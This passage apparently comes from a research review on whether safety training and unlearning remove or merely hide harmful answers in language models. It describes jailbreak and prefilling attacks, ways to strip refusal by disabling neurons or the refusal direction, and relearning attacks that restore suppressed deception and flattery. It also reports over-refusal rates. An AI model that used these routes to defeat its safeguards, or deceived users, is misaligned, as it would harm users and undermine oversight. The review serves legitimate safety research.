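Every method that made harmful answers less probable did far better than refusal training. Against ten handwritten jailbreak prompts, Safe Unlearning reduced attack success on Llama-3.1 from 67.8% to 0.8%, while refusal training reduced it only to 54.3%. The pattern also held on three Qwen2.5 models of 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The abstract's claim of a fall from over 70% to under 10% does not hold for the PAIR attack. With 100 requests per cell, differences of a few points between the better methods mean little.

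On Llama-3.1, Safe Unlearning raised over-refusal from 4.0% to 29.6%, while circuit breakers gave similar protection with a rate of 5.2%. On Mistral, Safe Unlearning had the lower over-refusal rate. Under attack, models trained with circuit breakers more often produced nonsense, while those trained with Safe Unlearning usually gave a readable refusal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect that adding harmless questions that look suspicious to the training data would reduce over-refusal.

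### Why the effect spreads to other crimes

The researchers call this generalisation a ripple effect. For example, a model trained not to give instructions for theft also becomes less likely to explain how to build a bomb. They attribute the effect to similarities among harmful answers. Many contain the same steps, such as using a false identity document, and many open with the same phrases, such as "Here's a plan". Harmful answers to different requests also cluster together in the model's activations, apart from helpful answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks change the request a great deal but barely change the answer, so a loss on the answer can work against attacks that were not used in training.

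The token probabilities support part of this account. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama-3.1 would begin its answer to one unseen harmful request with "Here" fell from 0.230 to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the same opening stayed at 0.93. The model therefore learned to avoid the phrase in harmful contexts, including new ones, rather than losing it altogether.

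Another explanation fits this equally well. The clusters show that the model could already tell harmful from harmless material before the training, and the training may have taught it to give one response to everything it recognises as harmful. The effect would then spread because the model recognises harm in general, without any loss of knowledge about bombs. The cluster plots don't distinguish between the two explanations because they only show the original model's activations. The same explanation could account for Yao and colleagues' result with unseen Harry Potter passages, since a model that recognises the book can avoid all of it.

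The effect is weaker where harmful content is harder to recognise or can take many forms. PAIR often succeeded with requests for persuasive articles, such as one denying the scale of a genocide, because a model can argue such a claim in many ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also attacked the Llama-3.1 model with 240 requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Many of the model's failures involved subtle discrimination or requests that are harmful only in some circumstances.

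### Lost knowledge or lost fluency?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat high perplexity on harmful answers as a measure of how thoroughly a model has unlearned harmful knowledge, but it is better read as a sign that the model has become very unlikely to write this kind of text. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. After Safe Unlearning, the perplexity on harmful answers was 589,000, higher than random guessing would give.

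A model that had never learned a recipe would still have low perplexity on its text, because it would predict ordinary English, such as "the" after "into" and a noun after "the". A perplexity of 589,000 means that at many positions the model puts almost all its probability on something else, such as a refusal. When attacked, the Safe Unlearning model did tend to repeat "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request".

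The size of a rise in perplexity also predicts attack success poorly. On Llama-3.1, DPO with the large β raised perplexity only from 1.71 to 2.2 but cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 87% to 12%. On Mistral, perplexity after RMU was more than 100 times that after DPO with the large β, but RMU protected less well against PAIR and the handwritten prompts. Across the three Qwen2.5 models, perplexity after Safe Unlearning ranged from 281 million to 261 trillion, while GCG success stayed between 1% and 5%.

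In Yao and colleagues' early tests, a high loss on harmful replies did not guarantee safe output. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, that loss had passed 60, but the model still answered harmful prompts with insults. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches. The strength of this evidence depends on how they calculated the loss. Their formula sums it over the answer, so a total of 60 on a 60-token reply would mean a perplexity of only 2.7. An average of 60 per token would mean a perplexity of about 10²⁶, which better fits their description of the loss as abnormally high.

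The zeros under prefilling show that the suppression in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' models goes beyond the opening words. The model in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* did worse on this point, since it gave the hidden name when given the start of the sentence. But a model that retains the answer and has learned to break off would also score zero. After Safe Unlearning, the two models still gave useful answers to 97% and 99% of harmless questions on related topics, such as the legal uses of a VPN or how a city's water supply works. Much of the knowledge behind the harmful answers was evidently still available.

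A test in another format, such as WMDP's multiple-choice questions, avoids the problem of style, but a model can score near chance on it and still have the knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method redirects activations while the model runs and leaves every weight unchanged, so the knowledge was still in the model.

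### A stronger refusal baseline

The weak result for refusal training in the table seems to contradict DOOR's experiments, in which refusal training alone gave nearly all the protection against prefilling. Most of the difference comes from the training data. DOOR's refusal examples included the openings of harmful answers, so the model practised stopping partway through. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their refusal baseline only on refusals that directly follow a plain request, while every method that beat it used harmful answers in training. The comparison shows that harmful answers are valuable training data, but it can't show that lowering their probability is the best way to use them.

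Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, tested RSFT, a stronger form of refusal training that repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to refuse the attacks. They compared it with circuit breakers and several unlearning defences, including Eraser, which uses gradient ascent, and CKU, which protects the neurons most important for safety and changes the others. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat, then Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MIX-JAIL is the paper's own collection of about 70,000 jailbreak prompts. JPU, in the last row, is the paper's proposed method.

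| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | MIX-JAIL | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 9.0 | 20.8 / 18.7 | 21.2 / 16.4 | 28.8 / 3.2 |
| RSFT | 2.3 / 1.9 | 8.9 / 6.5 | 15.2 / 15.1 | 36.4 / 6.0 |
| Eraser | 4.6 / 3.5 | 9.2 / 7.9 | 14.8 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4 / 3.3 | 6.9 / 7.1 | 13.5 / 15.7 | 27.8 / 5.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 4.8 / 3.7 | 7.1 / 7.5 | 11.2 / 14.8 | 29.8 / 5.6 |
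| CKU | 4.2 / 2.7 | 6.5 / 6.0 | 8.2 / 14.1 | 25.6 / 5.1 |
| JPU | 0.6 / 1.0 | 3.5 / 5.8 | 4.4 / 12.2 | 22.4 / 1.6 |

RSFT did about as well as Safe Unlearning overall and better under GCG, although it caused more over-refusal, especially on Llama 2. Refusal training can therefore be nearly as effective as a suppression loss when its data include attacks. Safe Unlearning still has an advantage in the data it needs, because in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests, models trained with it resisted jailbreaks even though their training data included none.

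### Training on the model's own failures

JPU (jailbreak path unlearning) is based on a diagnosis of why unlearning defences fail. Wang, Jian and colleagues took a model trained with Eraser and estimated which parameters mattered most for direct harmful requests and which mattered most for jailbreaks that still worked. The two groups hardly overlapped in the middle layers, but in later layers the jailbreaks' paths through the network converged with those of the direct requests and led to the same unsafe output. The researchers conclude that Eraser had changed the parameters used by direct requests and left other paths open. The evidence comes from importance scores on one defended model, so this conclusion may not apply to losses that work differently.

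The method repeats three steps. First, it tries prompts from about 200 jailbreak templates on the current model, keeps those the model is too unlikely to refuse, and creates new variants of them. Second, it traces which connections contribute most to the logit of "Sure" and subtracts their contribution on harmless text. Third, it trains the top 5% of these connections to produce a refusal and moves the model's activations closer to those of safe responses, while a likelihood loss on harmless data protects general ability.

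Despite its name, JPU has no term that lowers the probability of a harmful answer. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", and under its scheme the refusal part of JPU would count as policy-oriented alignment. JPU's low attack success is thus further evidence for refusal training on well-chosen data. An ablation supports the importance of choosing the data well, since the defence was consistently weaker with a fixed set of attacks than with attacks selected against the current model.

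The lead on MIX-JAIL probably overstates JPU's advantage. JPU's stock of attacks comes largely from the same families as the test prompts, including CodeChameleon, GPTFuzzer and AmpleGCG, and the requests in both come from the same set of 50. The templates were different, but the other defences had no comparable preparation. On Llama 3, even with this preparation, attack success fell only from 16.4% to 12.2%, and under AutoDAN on a second set of requests, both CKU and Safe Unlearning did slightly better than JPU.

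## What changes inside the model when a response is suppressed?

Training could make an unsafe answer rare by weakening the parts of the network that produce it, or by leaving those parts working and adding something that overrides them. Ordinary tests might not distinguish the two, but disabling an override would bring the answer back. Researchers have to examine the model's weights and activations as well as its text to tell them apart.

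Most of this work concerns the network's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each layer reads a running vector x, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and neuron i adds

g(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where kᵢ is the neuron's key vector, vᵢ is its value vector, and g is a function that turns most negative inputs into values near zero. The number g(kᵢ · x) is the neuron's activation. The value vector determines which words the neuron promotes, and the key vector determines when.

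### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most closely aligned with the direction in activation space defined by the probe's weights. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of them at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

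The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights hardly changed, and every part of the network, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the toxic neurons were less active after training.

For example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector (1, 0) and the residual stream is (0.5, 1). Their inner product is 0.5, which GPT-2's version of g turns into an activation of about 0.35. If earlier layers now add −0.7 to the first coordinate, the inner product becomes −0.2 and the activation about −0.08. The neuron has stopped promoting its words, although its own weights have not changed.

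Small changes to many weights can add up to the −0.7. Most GPT-2 neurons are inactive on any given input, with activations slightly below zero. If 70 such neurons have an activation of −0.1, and training moves the first coordinate of each value vector by +0.1, each neuron contributes −0.01, for a total of −0.7. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in the layers before a toxic neuron. They describe the result as an offset that bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them.

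Enlarging the key vectors of a few toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model returned toxicity to 0.458, about its original level, without raising perplexity, so the toxic neurons evidently still worked. The test is weaker evidence of how DPO had reduced toxicity, because amplifying neurons that promote swear words would probably make a model swear whatever the training had changed. The small weight changes are also weak evidence by themselves, since a short fine-tuning run usually leaves weights close to their starting values.

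### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up that Lee co-authored. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this change alone should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction on GPT-2 medium, 16.5% on Mistral-7B, 3.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% on Gemma-2-2B.

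Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. In each model, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO. The others contributed more, but the decreases were larger in total. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity pointed away from the toxic direction and did so by becoming more active.

Changing all the helpful neurons together produced about 85% of DPO's reduction on Llama, 94% on Gemma and more than the full reduction on the other two models. This result is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out the neurons whose shifts worked in the opposite direction, which make up nearly half of the total.

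The follow-up confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights and that its effect is spread widely, but disputed that the effect runs mainly through a few toxic neurons. It is still fair to say that these models bypass toxicity, but the bypass involves the whole network. Both studies used pre-trained models that continue a text, so the mechanism may differ in a chat model that has learned to refuse.

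### Safety in the first few tokens

For chat models, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training has its effect. They collected harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pre-trained versions. At position t of each answer, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

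KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once the chat model was some way into a harmful answer, it predicted the next word much as the pre-trained model did. What happened in these two is therefore fairly close to the invented case of a model that learns only to replace "Sure" with "Sorry".

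Changing the opening of a response can be enough to suppress a harmful answer because pre-training has already taught the model how refusals continue. The pre-trained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers made its answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Conversely, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers prefilled their answers with more tokens from a harmful response.

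Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin by giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once these nearly always begin with a refusal, it is almost never penalised for the later parts of a harmful answer. A suppression loss on whole harmful answers does penalise those later parts, but Zhao and colleagues found that DPO and NPO still changed the output mainly at the first few tokens.

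The comparison with the pre-trained model reflects all the training that turned it into a chat model, not just the safety training. Conversational style tends to show at the start of a reply, so safety training may not account for the whole early peak. The measurement shows where in the text the change appears, but weights anywhere in the network could have produced it.

### Neurons that hide a fact

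Machine unlearning makes it easier to look for what remains, because the target is a particular fact. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, asked whether unlearning weakens the neurons that support a fact or recruits others to oppose it. They scored each neuron by

A = h × ∂p/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the correct answer. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.1 scores +0.2, so it supports the answer. A negative score means the neuron opposes it. Erasing the fact should shrink the positive scores. Hiding it should make the negative scores larger and leave the positive ones mostly intact.

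The researchers added up the largest changes in each direction across the attention and MLP layers. For most of the unlearning methods they tested, the growth in negative influence was much larger than the fall in positive influence. They call the neurons that have come to suppress the answer spurious unlearning neurons.

This score has a weakness, because the derivative depends on p. In a choice between two answers, the derivative is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. A fall in p from 0.95 to 0.5 would therefore multiply every neuron's score by about five, even if its effect on the logits stayed the same. This increase could exaggerate the growth in negative influence and hide a fall in positive influence.

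The retraining results don't depend on the score. The researchers made 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 unlearn facts about celebrities. They then fine-tuned the models on either a tenth of the forgotten facts or 1,000 general instructions, and tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the new training data. The table shows accuracy after this retraining, in percent, first for Llama and then for Qwen. Before unlearning, accuracy was 91.9% for Llama and 78.8% for Qwen. After unlearning and before retraining, it was zero for every method.

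| Unlearning method | After retraining on a tenth of the facts | After retraining on general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 / 52.6 | 16.7 / 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 48.1 / 27.8 | 33.3 / 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 / 47.6 | 15.3 / 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 / 23.3 | 18.6 / 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 / 42.1 | 14.3 / 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 / 4.8 | 13.3 / 13.0 |

SSIUU, the researchers' own method, adds one term to gradient ascent with a retain loss. The term penalises changes in the scores of neurons that oppose the answer, which keeps their negative influence from growing. Because the two methods differ only in that term, the large drop in recovered facts with SSIUU is better evidence for the hiding explanation than the scores are. But NPO came close to SSIUU on Llama without that term, so hiding neurons can't be the only factor in how easily facts return.

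Small differences in the table mean little. Several of the rates, such as 68.42% and 31.58%, are multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests that some tests had only about 20 questions. A model can also guess some answers, such as a celebrity's nationality, once retraining gets it answering again.

### What a probe can read

Researchers can also look for remnants with a probe, which requires no retraining. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a tiny network of about 810,000 parameters to complete one secret sentence with certainty. They then applied gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and training on "I don't know" answers. All except gradient ascent made the secret very improbable, and NPO lowered its probability to 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. After every method, a probe on the network's activations still scored 100%.

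The probe separated activations on the memorised text from activations on similar text that the network had not memorised, but it did not reveal the secret itself. With only one secret, as the researchers acknowledge, a probe can score 100% by learning to recognise that text, so this probe's 100% is weak evidence about what survived.

A second version of the network, with nine secrets, allowed a better test because the probe had to classify a memorised text that was not in the probe's training data. The researchers trained this network to imitate the outputs of another that had never memorised anything. Its probability of recall fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, but the probe still scored 92%, compared with at most 66% on the network being imitated. Two models can therefore produce similar outputs while their activations reveal which one had memorised the secret.

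The evidence is weaker on Pythia-70M, a small pre-trained model. The probe scored 0.929 on passages such as software licences, both before unlearning and after gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training. With shuffled training labels, the probe's best layer reached that score about one time in twenty. Another version of the probe partly succeeded even on a Pythia model with random weights, which has memorised nothing, although not in the deepest layer.

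A probe may read information that the model doesn't use. Rupa and Andy tested this by removing the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M as the model ran. At that layer, the probe's advantage over a control comparison fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the memorised passages, and their log probability fell by at most 0.116 per token. A probe that succeeds after unlearning may therefore have found a trace that plays little part in producing the text.

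A failed probe doesn't prove that the information was erased either. Training Pythia-70M specifically to defeat the probe reduced the probe's accuracy in the deepest layer to zero. Because the probe got every label wrong, reversing its answers restored perfect accuracy.

The same study measured how fast the secret came back under direct training. In the tiny network, the secret's probability rose above 90% again within one to three steps. This result covers only the researchers' own edits to selected parts of the network, not the five published methods. The unedited network took two steps. The study had no comparison network that had never seen the secret, so the quick return can't be attributed to a remnant of it. A model this small might learn one short sentence almost as fast from scratch. Fifty steps of training on related text that did not contain the secret left its probability below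 0.3%.

### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Disabling parts of a model is a more direct way than probing to find out what it uses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers. They excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks, then set the remaining weights with the largest estimated contributions to zero. These made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

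Harmfulness under jailbreaks dropped sharply in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen2.5 models, while most general abilities remained largely intact. More frequent refusal was only part of the reason, because when refusal was also disabled, the models often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. Their ability to follow instructions declined the most, and they refused harmless requests more often, including some for financial advice.

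The weights were partly the same for different kinds of harm. Disabling the weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. These weights had almost no overlap with those important for trivia questions. A shared mechanism could help explain why the Safe Unlearning models trained on theft also gave less help with bombs, although Orgad and colleagues didn't test those models.

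Safety training seems to make the mechanism easier to separate from the rest of the model. In the pre-trained versions, the researchers could not reduce harmful answers as much without a greater loss of general ability. In checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, up to and including supervised fine-tuning, the separation depended largely on refusal and collapsed when they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, they could impair harmful answers beyond the effect of refusal. This is the best evidence here that a loss with a suppression component does more than add an override. But it comes from one sequence of checkpoints, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new loss.

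Training can reorganise the mechanism that produces harmful answers without removing it. The researchers had to disable the weights themselves to stop the harmful answers, and even then the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers, although some copied the form of harmful instructions without the useful detail. The researchers conclude that their intervention damaged the models' ability to produce harmful answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. They also note that the disabled weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, because a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all.

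### Safety that depends on a few neurons

Refusal relies on a different mechanism from harmful generation. Orgad and colleagues could impair either one without impairing the other. Several earlier studies had found that refusal in aligned models depends on a small share of neurons or on a single direction in the activations, so anyone with access to the weights can remove it with little effect on the model's other abilities.

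*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested whether W-DOOR, which combines weighted refusal training with NPO, avoids this weakness. It used three attacks on Gemma-2-2B. Two find and disable neurons important for safety, and the third removes the refusal direction. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | First neuron attack | Second neuron attack | Removal of refusal direction |
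|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| W-DOOR | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

W-DOOR helped considerably against the second attack, but the model's safety still depended on components that the other two attacks could disable. The researchers did not test W-DOOR on any other model. Circuit breakers also protected Llama-3-8B unevenly, with harmfulness of 0.16 under the first neuron attack and 0.79 under the second.

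The researchers' own method trains the model with DPO while its most important safety neurons are switched off. They disable more neurons as training proceeds, so the model has to learn to refuse by other means, and they switch all the neurons back on at the end. The preference data consisted of only 1,000 pairs, mixed with 1,000 harmless examples.

Most of the benefit came from switching off the right neurons. Under the first neuron attack, harmfulness was 0.23 when the safety neurons were switched off gradually during DPO training, and 0.38 when they were all switched off from the start. The same training left harmfulness at 0.50 with random neurons switched off and 0.52 with every neuron active. The trained models also resisted ordinary jailbreak prompts better, although the training data contained none. On Gemma, the average success rate across ten types of jailbreak prompt fell from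 41.6% to 13.2%, compared with 35.4% with W-DOOR.

When the first neuron attack ran for three times as many rounds, harmfulness on Gemma rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. On Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.11 to 0.25, still well below the original model's 0.81. The failure of the attacks suggests that the method spread safety more widely, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure this directly. They also did not test fine-tuning attacks, although anyone who can disable a model's neurons can also train it further.

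## Do suppressed responses return when the model is trained on unsafe examples?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including on the answers its developers suppressed. Small fine-tuning runs on harmful examples have undone refusal training in aligned models, and Tang and Khanna cite this weakness as a reason to check whether removed deception comes back. In a relearning test, researchers train the model on a few of the unwanted answers and then measure how often it gives unwanted answers to other prompts.

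### Relearning and fresh learning

The training data can be the exact examples from the forget set, which an outsider may not have, or new examples of the same kind, which are often easy to produce. A capable model can learn almost anything with enough training, so a return after ten steps is stronger evidence that the model had kept the suppressed responses than a return after ten thousand. The test items must also differ from the training examples, or the model could repeat what it has just memorised.

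Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of test prompts after suppression and to 80% after ten more training steps on unsafe examples. The suppression is easy to undo, but large models learn quickly, and the same ten steps might have had the same effect on a model that had never given such answers. To find out whether the suppressed model retained the behaviour, researchers need to train a second model, which never had the behaviour, on the same examples as a control. If the control reaches only 20%, the suppressed model probably retained much of what it appeared to have lost, but if the control also reaches 80%, the quick return is not evidence that it retained anything.

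Results without such a control are hard to interpret. This applies to the tiny network in the earlier probe study, which recovered its secret within one to three steps, and to a larger example in *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026). *BLADE* removed some of the invented biographies in TOFU using a loss that makes the model's predictions more uncertain, which is not a suppression loss. The model was then trained for one pass over all the removed biographies. A composite score for forgetting and general usefulness fell by 69% on average, and by 61% for a rival method. The training data contained the answers to the test questions, so a model with no trace of the biographies would probably have learned some of them too.

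### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. They object to counting training steps because the count has no reliable baseline and a method could do well by slowing fine-tuning without removing the information.

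They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the model's weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the training data had recorded that date, the weights after unlearning would differ only by chance. No developer can rerun pre-training with a changed history, so Deeb and Roger estimate what remains by attacking the model.

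One way to test whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights is to apply it to a collection of facts split at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help in guessing V. The year of one historical event, for instance, rarely reveals the year of another. Because the unlearning treated both parts alike, training on T can undo whatever suppressed the model's answers, but it can't teach the answers to V. If accuracy on V recovers, those answers must still have been in the weights. The attack can also run much longer than usual, since more training on T still doesn't reveal V. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a different attack might have succeeded.

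Most experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Three of the datasets contained facts the model had learned in pre-training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU sorted into subject groups with little overlap, and a version of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP with related questions filtered out. T had 628 items and V had 157. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because an unlearned fact should be gone in every format.

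They tested three unlearning methods. One was gradient ascent with a retain loss, which is a suppression loss. RMU, by contrast, disrupts internal activations, and a third method raised the likelihood of incorrect answers. For the main results, the researchers kept only unlearning runs that lowered accuracy on retained material by 5% or less. Their measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

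Both models receive the same retraining, so any general benefit from practice with multiple-choice questions affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. For all three methods, the recovery rate on pre-trained facts was at least 88%.

This early result is strong evidence that the methods hid most of the facts without removing them, but the measure makes the recovery look somewhat more complete than it was. A model that knows nothing would get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, so the model would have regained about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. Deeb and Roger also selected the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on V, which is reasonable for a determined attacker but slightly raises the measured recovery.

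A fourth dataset consisted of invented people and birth years, which the researchers first taught to the model by fine-tuning. The results suggest that tests on facts learned this way can overestimate how well unlearning holds up. TOFU may have the same problem, because the model also learns its biographies by fine-tuning. Most of the dangerous knowledge in a deployed model probably comes from pre-training.

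### When apparent resistance is damage

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned with a different method on hazardous biology and cybersecurity from WMDP. They also measured how far each method had changed the model's sensitivity to its weights. For weight i, the sensitivity is

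Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the ordinary next-token loss. A large value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on those texts. The shift caused by unlearning is

‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

written as a percentage. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate it for the target texts, for related texts that the model should still handle well, and for general text from Wikipedia. They class an update as globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts.

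The table gives the relative fall in accuracy on the hazardous questions after unlearning, the shifts on target and general text, and the percentage points of accuracy that relearning restored. The ATU, RSV and Obliviate updates hardly changed this model. LoKU+FILA trains low-rank adapters.

| Unlearning method | Fall in accuracy | Shift on target text | Shift on general text | Points restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
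| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.1%, −0.5%, 0.6% | 0.03%, 0.03%, 0.08% | 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU | 48.4% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 30.2 |
| NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 29.4%, 32.0%, 9.3% | 6.1%, 6.6%, 7.6% | 1.9%, 2.2%, 0.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 (range includes both RMU versions) |
| Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with retain loss, LoKU+FILA | 55.1%, 55.1%, 58.9% | 4.2%, 2.8%, 14.2% | 15.3%, 11.4%, 12.2% | 0 to 1.2 |

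Relearning restored nearly all the accuracy that RMU had removed. The methods in the bottom row reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. If that level was 25%, the original model scored between 56% and 61%. RMU's relative drop of 48.4% is then 27 to 29 points, and relearning restored 27.4 points. The same calculation gives similar results for the adaptive version.

The models in the bottom row regained almost none of the suppressed responses, but this isn't good evidence that they resisted training on unsafe examples. Their perplexity on general text had risen by a factor of a hundred or more, and their accuracy on unrelated subjects had dropped sharply. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that these models recovered little because they had already collapsed.

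Gradient ascent with a retain loss led to opposite outcomes in the two studies. Deeb and Roger limited how much the method could damage retained material and recovered most of the facts, while Ataee and Triantafillou, whose model had collapsed, recovered almost none. A relearning result is therefore informative only alongside a measure of the model's general ability, ideally with every method held to the same limit on damage.

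The top row is a partial control. The attack added at most 0.6 points to models that had lost almost nothing, so it taught them little beyond what they already knew. But the row doesn't show how much a model with no hazardous knowledge would have learned from the same training, which we would need to know to separate relearning from fresh learning.

Across the 11 models, those with a larger shift on target text tended to show greater recovery (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). This evidence is modest because it comes from a single base model and benchmark, and because the three nearly unchanged models have low values on both measures, which would produce much of the correlation by themselves. In the five models from RMU to DPO, the shift ranges only from 6.1% to 7.6% while recovery ranges from 5.9 to 30.2 points, so the size of the shift can't explain most of the difference in recovery among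 those five.

### Relearning a behaviour from ten examples

Training on independent facts doesn't work as a test for behaviours, because examples of a behaviour are not independent of each other. A model trained to flatter users on ten questions may learn to flatter them on every question, even if it has never done so before. A control model is therefore more important for behaviours than for facts.

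The tests also differ in what returns. If the training data did not supply a recovered date, the date was in the weights. In Tang and Khanna's flattery tests, the user's message already contains the false claim, so the model only has to agree with it. To give harmful instructions, a model needs both the willingness to answer and the knowledge to answer correctly. Further training on a few examples could restore the willingness without the knowledge. This happened with some of the harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, which copied the form of instructions but lacked the useful detail.

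Tang and Khanna attacked the two methods that had removed deception most thoroughly, counterfactual distillation and PACT. Both train the model to give its own honest answer under pressure. The attack trained the model to give deceptive answers under the same pressure, one example per step. Some training pairs came directly from the forget set, and others came from questions used in neither the removal training nor the test. They then tested the models on 273 other questions for QwQ and 103 for R1, leaving out any question the attack had retaught.

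The table shows the percentage of test questions that the string-matching program flagged. Before any removal, this rate was 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for R1.

| Model and method | Before attack | Ten exact pairs | Ten flattery pairs | Ten pairs from unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 1.1 | 65.2 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9 | 59.3 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| R1, counterfactual distillation | 4.9 | 82.5 | same as exact pairs | 80.6 |
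| R1, PACT | 6.8 | 78.6 | same as exact pairs | 77.7 |

These rates are higher than a judge would give, because the program also counts some honest mistakes as deception. Most of the deception had still returned when a language model audited the flagged answers, which put the rate at 52% after training on the exact pairs and 61–69% after training on the unseen ones.

An attacker doesn't need the developer's forget set. On QwQ, pairs from unseen questions were about as effective as flattery pairs from the forget set. The exact pairs had less effect because seven of the ten came from MASK, the benchmark of lying under a persona, while most of the test questions were about flattery. An attacker doesn't need the original wording of the deceptive answers either. When Tang and Khanna paired the same prompts with newly sampled deceptive answers, ten pairs still raised the rate to 60.8% on QwQ and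 64.1% on R1 after counterfactual distillation.

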